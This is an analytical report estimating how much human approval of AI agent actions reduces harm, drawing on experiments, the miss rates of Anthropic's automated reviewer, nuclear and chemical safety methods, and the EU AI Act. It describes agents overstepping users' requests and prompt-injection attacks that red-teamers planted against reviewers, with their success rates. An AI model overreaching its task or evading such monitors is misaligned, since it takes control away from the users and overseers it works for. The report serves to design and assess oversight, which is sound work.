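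In sampled re-review, a second person carefully checks a random sample of past decisions. Of the four methods, only this one can find harmful requests that an approver allowed, but it works poorly when such requests are rare. If the second person checks 1,000 approved requests and finds nothing harmful, the true share of harmful requests among those approved could still be as high as 0.3%. When only one request in 1,000 is harmful, an approver who allowed everything could easily pass. Sampling more heavily from deletions, payments and outside messages helps. Yu and colleagues also suggest re-checking long runs of approvals. This is a sensible way to choose a sample, but a long run is weak evidence of carelessness because a good agent produces long runs too.

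Decision time is useful mainly when it is very short. The share of requests approved faster than anyone could read them is a rough minimum for w, the share allowed without looking. A long decision time is weak evidence of careful review, because the approver may have been doing something else. Among the four prompt designs that Hossain and colleagues tested, the slowest wasn't the safest. Participants with a full log of events took a median of 38.6 seconds and allowed 32.5% of unsafe requests. Those with a summary of the consequences took a median of 33.2 seconds and allowed 24.2%, although the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

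An edit shows that the approver read at least part of the request. But edits are rare when the agent works well, many products don't allow them, and someone who corrects the wording of an email may still overlook its attachment.

The refusal rate comes last because it counts correct and mistaken refusals together. It is more useful when reviewers record their reasons, and under the ICO guidance, organizations should log those reasons whenever a reviewer overrides an AI decision. If the reason identifies the actual danger, the refusal is a confirmed catch, but the log still omits the harmful requests that reviewers approved.

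Hsu and colleagues would use these indicators to decide how independent an agent is in practice. If the logs show that approvers consistently approve requests by reflex, they would classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks alone and asks for help only when uncertain, even if its settings require approval for every important action. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established thresholds for reflexive approval. A minimum refusal rate would be a mistake, because approvers could meet it by refusing safe requests.

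## Changing the approval step so that it catches more

If a test shows that approvers miss most harmful requests, the team can redesign the approval step before giving up on it. A redesign can change which actions the step covers, what the prompt shows, how well approvers judge it, how much they rely on the agent, or how many prompts they face. It can also make approvers refuse more of everything, so a lower miss rate means little without the false refusal rate.

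### Asking less often

Allowing safe requests without a prompt reduces the approver's load and makes harmful requests a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them harmful. An approver with d′ = 2 who refuses 3% of the safe requests makes about 30 needless refusals and has a 55% chance of catching the harmful one. If a filter allows 900 of the safe requests automatically, the approver can refuse 10% of the remaining safe requests, which is about 10 needless refusals, and have a 76% chance of catching the harmful one.

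The filter will also let some harmful actions through, which lowers coverage. In this example the team still gains if at least 72% of the harm (0.55 / 0.76) reaches the approver. The calculation is optimistic, though, because a filter removes the requests that are easiest to recognize as safe. The rest are harder to judge, so d′ probably falls.

The most direct test of showing people fewer prompts found no gain in catch rate. In the simulated day from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a second group of 44 people answered 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. All seven overreaching actions still reached them, and they blocked 53.9%, compared with 59.6% in the group that was asked about all 18 actions. That gap could be chance, but one would expect an improvement when bad requests go from 7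 in 18 to 7 in 10, and there was no sign of one. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, perhaps because the remaining prompts were harder, and their total time fell from 142 seconds to 120. A session of 18 actions is too short to wear anyone out, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of sparing a developer 150 prompts in an afternoon.

Letting users write the filter worked less well. A third group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut their prompts to an average of 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, so their "allow" rules were only a small part of the problem.

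They had picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people without rules. Selection could explain part of that difference, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts from it, but it can't explain the 20-point gap, which counts all seven actions for everyone. Maybe writing rules made people feel that the screening was already done, but we can't tell from this experiment.

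Both private-data actions went beyond the task, so a firmer rule of "never" would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Only 10 of the 35 chose that rule.

Products can also cut prompts by learning from past clicks. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show fatigue. A product that stops asking about actions a tired user keeps approving would lower coverage where the user had stopped reading the prompts. Actions that do little damage and are easy to undo are safer candidates for fewer prompts, whatever the user's click history.

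### Approving plans instead of single commands

Approving a plan replaces dozens of prompts with one, which greatly reduces the approver's load. It improves coverage less than it seems to, because the approver sees what the agent intends to do, and the harm may come from a command that isn't in the plan.

Users refuse 39% of Claude Code plans and 3% of single requests. The difference is a poor reason to think that plan approval catches more harmful actions, because Anthropic offers no evidence that the refused plans were dangerous. Someone who refuses 39% of plans because they want a different library or a smaller change will also refuse 39% of harmful plans, but this prevents little harm, because the agent returns with a revised plan that fixes the objection and still contains the harmful step.

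A team can test whether users can tell harmful plans from ordinary ones by planting a harmful step in some plans. If users refused 45% of the plans with a planted step and 39% of the ordinary ones, d′ would be about 0.15, which is barely better than guessing.

A sensible-looking plan may also falsely reassure people. In the second of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether a web agent's answers were correct, using summaries in three formats. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified this by saying the agent's approach was reasonable. A plan mostly describes the agent's approach, so it could have the same effect, but a study of 12 people is only weak evidence for this.

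Approvals can also come partway through the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results measure speed and preference, not harm caught. But stopping before each risky stage lets a person decide before any damage from that stage occurs, so it can raise coverage compared with a review at the end, and it takes less effort than approving every command.

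### Showing effects instead of raw commands

Changing what the prompt displays affects v first, because a reviewer can't catch a danger that the prompt doesn't show. The change may also make visible dangers easier to recognize.

Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 people using each. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth had the same facts as the third but quoted the instruction at the top and stated the combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, participants read there that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and they had to decide for themselves whether that broke the instruction.

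The first three columns of figures below are measurements. The last two use those measurements and the signal detection formulas to estimate what the same people would catch if they refused only 3% of safe requests, as in ordinary use of Claude Code.

| Screen | Unsafe requests allowed | Safe requests refused | Median time | d′ | Catch rate at 3% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 s | 1.3 | 27% |
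| Exact details added | 43% | 10% | 23 s | 1.4 | 33% |
| Instruction and log added | 33% | 13% | 39 s | 1.6 | 39% |
| Same facts, effect stated | 24% | 14% | 33 s | 1.8 | 46% |

Misses fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, but partly because people refused more of everything. The estimated gain in ordinary use is smaller, with the catch rate rising from 27% to 46%. That would modestly raise the risk reduction factor, from 1.19 to 1.38 at a coverage of 0.6 and from 1.35 to 1.78 at 0.95.

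Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people allowed was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. People with either screen allowed 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

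However, participants took 17 seconds longer per decision with the fourth screen than with the short description, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts. They also rated the work as much more demanding (43 on a workload scale of 0 to 100, up from 27). Few people would put up with that for every file edit, so a detailed screen makes most sense for a small number of important requests.

More information can also split people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading buttons. Supervising made them less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which reflects caution more than detection. But the display put the agent's written plan beside a live view, and eight participants said they often missed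 actions while switching between the two.

An effect label also has to be accurate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* includes a separate test of a language model that labels tools by reading their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 new tools, its action labels fully matched the human labels 69% of the time. When a simulated user banned a category of action, the labels failed to block 14% of the tools in that category. An approval screen that shows "reads records" for a tool that can also delete them is worse than one that shows the raw command, at least for an approver who knows the tool.

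*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends making it clearer whether an action can be undone. This seems sensible because it helps people see which requests deserve their time, but none of these experiments measured its effect on the catch rate. Until one does, an assessor should not assume that a "cannot be undone" label raises that rate.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Giving the approver separate evidence makes their errors less dependent on the agent's, and in theory this is the most valuable change. In THERP, with a basic error rate of 0.1, moving from high to low dependence cuts the miss rate from 0.55 to 0.145. But these values are based on expert judgment, and no experiment on agent approvals has isolated the effect.

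Hossain and colleagues come closest. Their software records the calls the agent makes and tracks which files came from which, so the effect statement never relies on the agent's account. But the log screen used the same records, and nobody saw the same facts in the agent's words, so the experiment can't show how much the independent source contributed.

Such a recorder can fail too. In a test on 120 scripted violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It caught 86% of the violations that built up over several steps, and 64% when some of the events went unrecorded. An approver who trusts the effect statement will probably miss whatever the recorder misses, because they now depend on the recorder instead of the agent. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries. A team that plants harmful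 requests could run this test by giving a few of them reassuring summaries.

Simpler evidence may be enough for common dangers. Before a deletion, the approval software can count the matching records or list the matching files. Anthropic now gives its reviewing model the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and a product could show a human the same information. Running a check takes little time (a median of 24 milliseconds for Hossain and colleagues' recorder). Most of the effort is in building one for each kind of tool and keeping it working as the tools change.

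### Requiring an active step

Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing function* for a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice. For approvals, the aim is to lower w, the share of harmful requests that people allow without looking. Suppose approvers allow half of harmful requests without looking and miss 29% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 65%. An active step that ended all reflexive approvals would lower the miss rate to 29% and, at a coverage of 0.6, raise the risk reduction factor from 1.3 to 1.7.

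Experiments on forcing designs have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people found the most effective designs the most frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These may well be the same people who click through prompts.

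Ghosh and colleagues ran the test closest to plan approval. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the five. Before judging the work, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. In the raw results, it beat the what-if question but wasn't reliably better than no question at all. Once they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were less than half the odds with no question. An assessor shouldn't give credit for a question like this when the evidence is so contradictory. Participants' opinions are no better a guide,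 since they found the what-if question more helpful.

Asking approvers for a specific prediction before showing them the request looks more promising. For the agent that wants to delete 4,000 "duplicate" customer records, the software could first ask the approver how many duplicates they expect. Someone who types 300 and then sees 4,000 has a reason to stop, which they wouldn't get from reading "removing duplicate records". The handbook's figures also suggest that active participation helps. Its median chance of missing an error is 0.01 for checks with active participation, against 0.2 for routine checks without written materials. However, these figures rest heavily on expert judgement, and nobody has confirmed them for agents.

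*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a related idea from chemical plants, which Henderson and Cross proposed in 2005. Operators who load drums into a reactor would record a unique number from every drum, so that they couldn't sign off the batch without going to each one. Copying a database's name from the prompt into a box is a weaker version, because it proves only that the approver has read the name. It doesn't help if the name is right and the command is wrong.

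Any check that reviewers must do before approving should give a different result for a harmful request than for a harmless one. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a hidden defect had still run tests and looked at the results, but usually not in a way that would have revealed it. Counting the records that a deletion would remove can reveal that it matches too many, but not that it matches the right number of the wrong records.

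An extra step that applies only when the reviewer refuses an action will probably raise the miss rate, as having to type in corrections did in the greenhouse gas experiment.

### Enforced delays

A delay is the easiest forcing function to build, because the software only has to disable the "allow" button briefly. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested a 10-second wait on people answering science questions. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. When trust was above 8, the software made them wait before giving a final answer, and they switched to wrong AI answers less often.

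This is weaker support for delaying approvals than it looks, because these participants already had their own answer to compare with the AI's, whereas an approver usually has only the agent's proposal. The participants also got feedback on every question, which approvers rarely do.

Timing also seems to matter. In related experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add reasons why its answer might be wrong. Doing this only when people's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Reasons that always appeared helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with them than with no reasons. If pauses work the same way, people would soon use a pause on every prompt to look at something else.

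However, a product would struggle to find the right moments for a delay. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust, and when they tried to infer it from behaviour instead, they were poor at detecting when it was high or low. A practical substitute is to delay only irreversible actions. A ten-second delay adds about 17 minutes a day if it applies to 100 prompts, but less than a minute if it applies to five. The size of the benefit for approvals is unknown, so a team should measure it with planted requests before claiming any.

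Some products might instead let a reversible action run after a short countdown unless the user cancels it. That saves clicks, but every such action runs when the user is away. For harm that is hard to undo, such a countdown shouldn't count toward coverage.

### A second approver

With two approvers, a harmful action goes ahead only if both miss it. If m₁ is the first approver's miss rate and m₂ is the chance that the second misses a request *given that the first has missed it*, the combined miss rate is m₁ × m₂. As with the agent and the first approver, how much risk the second approver removes depends on how much the first failure raises the chance of the second.

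Software inspections show that a second reviewer can be almost independent of the first. Single inspectors found about 53% of faults and pairs found about 76%, close to the 78% that two completely independent inspectors would have found. This gives an m₂ of about 0.51 and a dependence of only 0.08, between THERP's low and moderate levels.

The THERP handbook assigns a second checker on a routine task a median miss rate of 0.5, so a second check roughly halves the misses. It counts no further reduction from additional checkers.

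Hospitals have tried second checks on a much larger scale, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, summarized by Human Reliability, found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer medication errors or less harm than single checking.

In a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. Nurses followed the rules on mandatory double checks more than 90% of the time, yet those checks had no significant association with errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, errors were slightly but significantly less common. They may have asked for help when something looked odd, which would give the second nurse a reason to pay attention. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so the nurses who chose to double-check may just have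 been more careful.

Truly independent double checks, in which neither person tells the other what to expect, took place in only 1% of cases. In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by asking "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The second nurse then looks for morphine 5 mg and tends to find it. Some nurses at one hospital called the worst version a "goldfish check", in which a colleague glances at a bag of clear fluid from across the room and can confirm only that it contains no goldfish. This research doesn't show that independent checks fail, because a rule requiring two people rarely produces one.

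A 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies of double-checking outside healthcare, and no evidence that two people detected more errors than one. In three chemical manufacturing studies, pairs cross-checked the automation less than individuals did and noticed fewer of its failures. Most of the nine studies were small and used students, so they may have missed a modest benefit.

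An approval screen can easily turn a second approval into a primed check by showing the agent's explanation and perhaps a note that a colleague has already approved. If that colleague is senior, the second approver may also hesitate to object, a problem that Watson and Sides found at the nuclear operator they reviewed. The next table shows how much priming could increase misses. It uses the mean miss rate for a reviewer taking commands from a queue (0.29) and the rate for Anthropic's testers (0.86), and assumes that both approvers are equally good.

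| Approvers | Miss rate, starting from 0.29 | Factor at q = 0.6 | Miss rate, starting from 0.86 | Factor at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.29 | 1.7 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Two, high dependence | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Two, independent | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 1.18 |

If the first approver is inattentive, adding a second inattentive one provides almost no extra protection, even if the two are fully independent. A team would do better to fix the first approval.

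The table's figures also hold only if the first approver stays as careful as before. If knowing that there is a second approver raises the first one's miss rate from 0.29 to 0.5, and the second misses 56% of what gets through (the handbook's mean), the combined miss rate is 0.28, almost the same as with the original single approver.

To keep the approvals independent, the software can send the request to both people at once and hide each person's answer from the other. It is better still to show them different evidence, such as the command for one and the affected records for the other. If either person can block the action, needless refusals nearly double, from 3% to 5.9% when their mistakes are independent. Each request also takes a second person's time, and that person may be hard to find. Intensive care nurses interviewed in 2023 said that difficulty finding a second checker was one barrier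 to doing the check properly. Two approvers are therefore most realistic for a small number of payments, deletions and releases.

Adding a third or fourth check is rarely the right fix. Human Reliability repeats a story, possibly embellished, about a site that added another check each time the last one failed. The site had seven checks before anyone looked for a different solution. The checkers all worked together, and each presumably trusted that one of the others was looking.

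## Combining approval with other safeguards and setting the credit

Without an approval step, a team's agent might carry out ten harmful actions a year, all about equally damaging. If 60% of them need approval and the approver catches 13.6% of those, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the step stops 10 × 0.6 × 0.136 ≈ 0.8 of them and leaves about 9.2.

The team could have approvers check the affected data themselves before answering. With a basic error rate of 0.1 and low dependence on the agent, they would catch 85.5% of the harmful actions they review, leaving 4.9 harmful actions. If the team also required approval for the actions that cause 95% of the harm, 1.9 would remain. The last column assumes that harmful actions happen independently.

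| Approval step | q | c | Harmful actions left per year | Factor | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts | 0.6 | 0.136 | 9.2 | 1.09 | 0.01% |
| Approvers check the data | 0.6 | 0.855 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 0.8% |
| The same, with wider coverage | 0.95 | 0.855 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 15% |

Even the best version of approval leaves at least one harmful action in about 85% of years. That may be acceptable for overwritten files, but a team that can't tolerate a single leak of customer data needs another safeguard as well. The 85.5% is much less certain than the 13.6%, because it comes from expert judgement about nuclear plants rather than from observing people approve an agent's actions.

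### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Left per year, starting from c = 0.136 | Left per year, starting from c = 0.855 |
|---|---|---|
| None (q = 0.6) | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Coverage rises to 0.95 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| Approvers never miss | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half of the waiting harm is invisible in the prompt | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| One refused action in five happens anyway | 9.3 | 5.9 |

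Wider coverage prevents half an action a year with inattentive approvers and three with careful ones. A small increase in coverage (q) raises the share of risk removed by c times that increase, and a small increase in the catch rate (c) raises it by q times that increase, so improving whichever of the two is lower removes more risk.

The flaws in the last two rows make little difference when approvers miss nearly everything, but they can greatly weaken a good approval step. If both flaws applied to the version with 95% coverage, 6.8 harmful actions would remain instead of 1.9.

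The factor does not depend on the starting figure of ten. If the agent caused twenty harmful actions a year, the best version would still cut them by a factor of 5.3, leaving 3.8 a year. An assessor should therefore report the number of harmful actions that remain as well as the factor, because a dangerous agent can still cause more harm than a safe one even if approval reduces its harm by a larger factor.

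### Why safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

In the tester experiment, the reviewing model in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which reduced risk by a factor of 9.1. Human approval reduced it by a factor of 1.16. Multiplying the two factors gives 10.5, but that may not be the actual reduction for a team that uses both.

That would be right only if people were as likely to catch a command the model missed as one it caught. Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that the model allowed. The other figures in the table follow from the totals.

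| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 137 (14.6%) of the 937 commands that the model caught, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that it missed. Adding a person to the model therefore cut misses from 116 to 110, a factor of 1.05, compared with the factor of 1.16 that people achieved across all 1,053 commands.

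People caught only six of the 116, so the 95% interval for the 5.2% is wide. It runs from about 2% to 11%, which puts the person's contribution between 1.02 and 1.12. If the two checks were independent, people would have caught about 16, and the chance of catching six or fewer would be under 1%. The overlap is therefore probably real, although these figures treat every command as a separate case. If many testers saw the same few commands, the result could depend on one or two of them.

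Neither check used the other's verdict, so the overlap presumably arises because commands that look acceptable to a model also tend to look acceptable to a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the number of checks provides little assurance, because checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. The overlap could be worse in everyday use, since a person who knows that a model has already passed a request has a reason to review it less carefully.

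People may also add more in real use than in the experiment. In most of the misses Anthropic examined when it built auto mode, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might take "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server, for instance. Users are well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what they meant. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment gave this advantage little chance to show.

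The factor of 9.6 assumes that either check can stop an action. If the person decides after the model and can overrule it, a harmful action is stopped only when both object. Both objected to 137 of the 1,053 commands, which lowers the factor to 1.15. That is probably too pessimistic, because a user would see that the model had blocked the action, and the testers had no such warning. Auto mode avoids the problem for its most serious category, sending code or secrets outside, which the model is designed never to approve. Users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

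For the team with ten harmful actions a year, suppose the same six go through both the model and a person. The model alone leaves 4.66 a year, and adding the person lowers that to 4.63. Nearly all of the remainder comes from the four actions that go through neither check. Taking away the agent's production credentials or keeping better backups might halve the harm from those four, which would remove almost sixty times as much harm as adding the person.

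A workable method is to put the safeguards in order and estimate what each one stops *among the harm that gets past the ones before it*. Nuclear analysts also set a lower limit on the joint probability of several human failures in one accident. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) collected these limits, and common values are around 1 in 100,000. Below that, rare events that analysts normally ignore, such as an operator having a heart attack, start to matter. Simply multiplying the failure rates of five safeguards that each fail one time in ten would reach that limit.

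### How the automated reviewer does in other tests

The model's 89% catch rate is one of several published results, and they differ a lot.

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it is based on only nine misses in 52 actions, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a model to catch.

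Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had held back. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions against treating this figure as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the model's weak points.

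Another company, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in content that agents read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks. The result for OpenAI's Codex is more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its own automated reviewer, so that reviewer reduced the risk by a factor of about 3.3. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

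*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, reports the least favourable results. It tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above 17%. Much of the difference came from file edits. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the reviewing model because auto mode allows edits inside the project. If harm were spread evenly over those 253 actions, even a perfect reviewer would reduce it by a factor of only 2.7. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control, but that review helps only if it happens before the edit causes damage.

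Agreement among experts sets a modest upper benchmark for any reviewer, human or automated. Caldwell and colleagues had professional security testers label agent actions as inside or outside the user's instructions. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of real violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The experts scored 0.78 against one another, and the best of eight models scored 0.66. When a model saw only a general policy without the user's request, it caught almost no violations. A human reviewer who sees a command without knowing what the user asked for has a similar disadvantage.

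#### From option to default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan. Non-interactive runs, programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, and the configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

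A risk assessment from early 2026 that says "the user approves each command" may therefore describe a setting that the team no longer uses.

### How process safety credits human action

Safety analysts in the chemical industry have for decades estimated how much an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk, a problem very similar to estimating the effect of human approval on AI agent actions. They usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates risk to the nearest factor of ten. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and reduces that frequency for each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer.

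*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) lists the requirements for an independent protection layer. The layer must be independent of the cause of the problem and of the other layers, and it must be able to act fast enough and strongly enough. The company must maintain the layer, show that it achieves the claimed failure rate, and document and periodically audit all of this.

Analysts normally assign a failure probability of 0.1, a risk reduction factor of 10, to an operator who meets these conditions and has at least 20 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and finish the response. Some companies accept 5 or 10 minutes when everything happens in the control room. A basic analysis normally goes no lower than 0.1, but a full human reliability analysis can go to 0.01 if the operator has more than 40 minutes and the alarm equipment meets a higher standard.

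Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses similar numbers. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as typical for a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also sets the threshold at a risk reduction factor of 10. Above that, the alarm and the operator's response together count as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a much stricter engineering standard.

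Practice varies more than the guidance does. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give operators no credit, while others claim a credit of more than 10. According to *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), the field's reference books from 2001 and 2015 allow a human response as one layer in a scenario, but leave it to the analyst to decide whether a person is the best choice.

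#### Applying the conditions to approvals

Independence is the hardest condition for an approval step to meet. Under Bridges and Clark's rule, if someone in a workgroup makes the mistake that starts an incident, nobody else in that workgroup counts as protection against it. The workgroup includes supervisors, because trust builds quickly, and even maintenance and operations staff usually trust each other too much to count as separate. The checking group needs its own staff, an incentive to find mistakes, and audit results showing that it works independently.

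A developer who gives an agent a task, reads its explanations and wants the task finished closely resembles a member of the agent's workgroup. On a strict reading, that developer's approvals would get no credit. I think that goes slightly too far, since even Anthropic's testers refused some dangerous commands, but no credit is closer to the measurements than a factor of 10 is. HSE's own specialists also describe demonstrating independence for operators and their tasks as "problematic" in a presentation (HSE, 2016).

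He and colleagues suggest practical grounds for treating two human actions as independent, including a long interval between them, different people under low stress, separate cues, and a successful action in between. They also report a simulator study as evidence against assuming too much dependence. Every crew that failed to act in time at first succeeded at a later opportunity, although most analysts had predicted a much higher failure rate. By then, the crews had more time, less to deal with, and new evidence that an instrument was wrong. An approver who gets new evidence about the affected records has at least one of these advantages, while one who only rereads the agent's explanation has none.

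The time condition is easier to meet because the action waits for approval. It is not met if the approval request expires and the action then goes ahead, or if a deadline makes refusing impractical.

Most approval steps lack the last condition, proof. Bridges and Clark object to companies claiming 0.1 on the basis of a procedure and a training programme. In their example, a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses needs 2,600 tests a year to check every operator on every response. At 10 minutes each, the tests take about 430 hours, or 1% of the operators' working time. Testing a sample would take far less.

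The alarm-response tests used at three chemical companies would need changing for approvals. A supervisor handed the operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response, so the test didn't measure whether the operator would have noticed the alarm. Approvers mostly fail by not noticing a problem, so asking them what they would do about a dangerous command would prove almost nothing. Planting dangerous requests among the real ones would test whether they notice.

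A factor of 10 is also too generous as a starting point for approvals, because plant alarms are supposed to be more selective and have clearer instructions. HSE says that only matters worthy of an operator's attention should trigger an alarm, and that each safety alarm should have a simple written response. An agent that asks permission for hundreds of harmless commands doesn't meet the first requirement, and a general instruction to "review carefully" doesn't meet the second.

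### What the EU AI Act and a security scoring system require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The article sets no catch rate and doesn't say how to test whether oversight works, so complying with it supports no particular value of c. Leaving out a number is defensible, since one figure could hardly suit every kind of high-risk system, and the article does ask for measures in proportion to the risk. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address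 design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

Its most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, does use numbers in its scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, but they aren't based on any measurement of the approver. The system rates ten traits that make an agent riskier at 0, 0.5 or 1. An agent scores 0 for acting without human verification if a human is "always in loop", whether that person catches 14% of harmful requests or 90%.

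### A table of defensible credit

The table below gives ranges an assessor could defend today, assuming prompts show the danger and refusals hold. Otherwise, the assessor should multiply the catch rate by v and s before using the formula.

| Approval arrangement | Catch rate | Factor at q = 0.6 | Factor at q = 0.95 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts, as Anthropic tested them | 0.12–0.16 | 1.07–1.10 | 1.12–1.18 | Measured |
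| Routine prompts, more attentive users | 0.27–0.47 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3–1.8 | Inferred |
| Routine prompts on top of an automated reviewer | 0.02–0.11 of what the reviewer missed | 1.00–1.02 extra | 1.01–1.08 extra | Catch rate measured (six catches), factors inferred |
| Selective review of high-impact requests | 0.45–0.70 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.7–3.0 | Inferred |
| Independent verification before approval | 0.77–0.90 | 1.9–2.2 | 3.7–6.9 | Inferred |

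The catch rates for more attentive users come from two experiments in which people supervised agents, and are adjusted to the 3% refusal rate of ordinary use. The row for an automated reviewer assumes that the person and the model cover the same actions. Its factors are smaller than the 1.02 to 1.12 found among the testers because some harm reaches neither check.

For selective review, the starting point is the best screen tested by Hossain and colleagues, which quoted the user's instruction and stated the action's effect. Their participants would catch about 46% of unsafe requests if they refused 3% of safe ones, and 69% if they refused 10%. Someone who sees five requests a day can probably tolerate the higher refusal rate. Under the nuclear handbook, a rare check with a warning attached could be credited with catching 92%, but no experiment on agents supports a figure near that. Selective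 review also tends to have low coverage. If the flagged requests carry only 30% of the expected harm, catching 70% of the unsafe ones reduces total expected harm by a factor of only 1.27.

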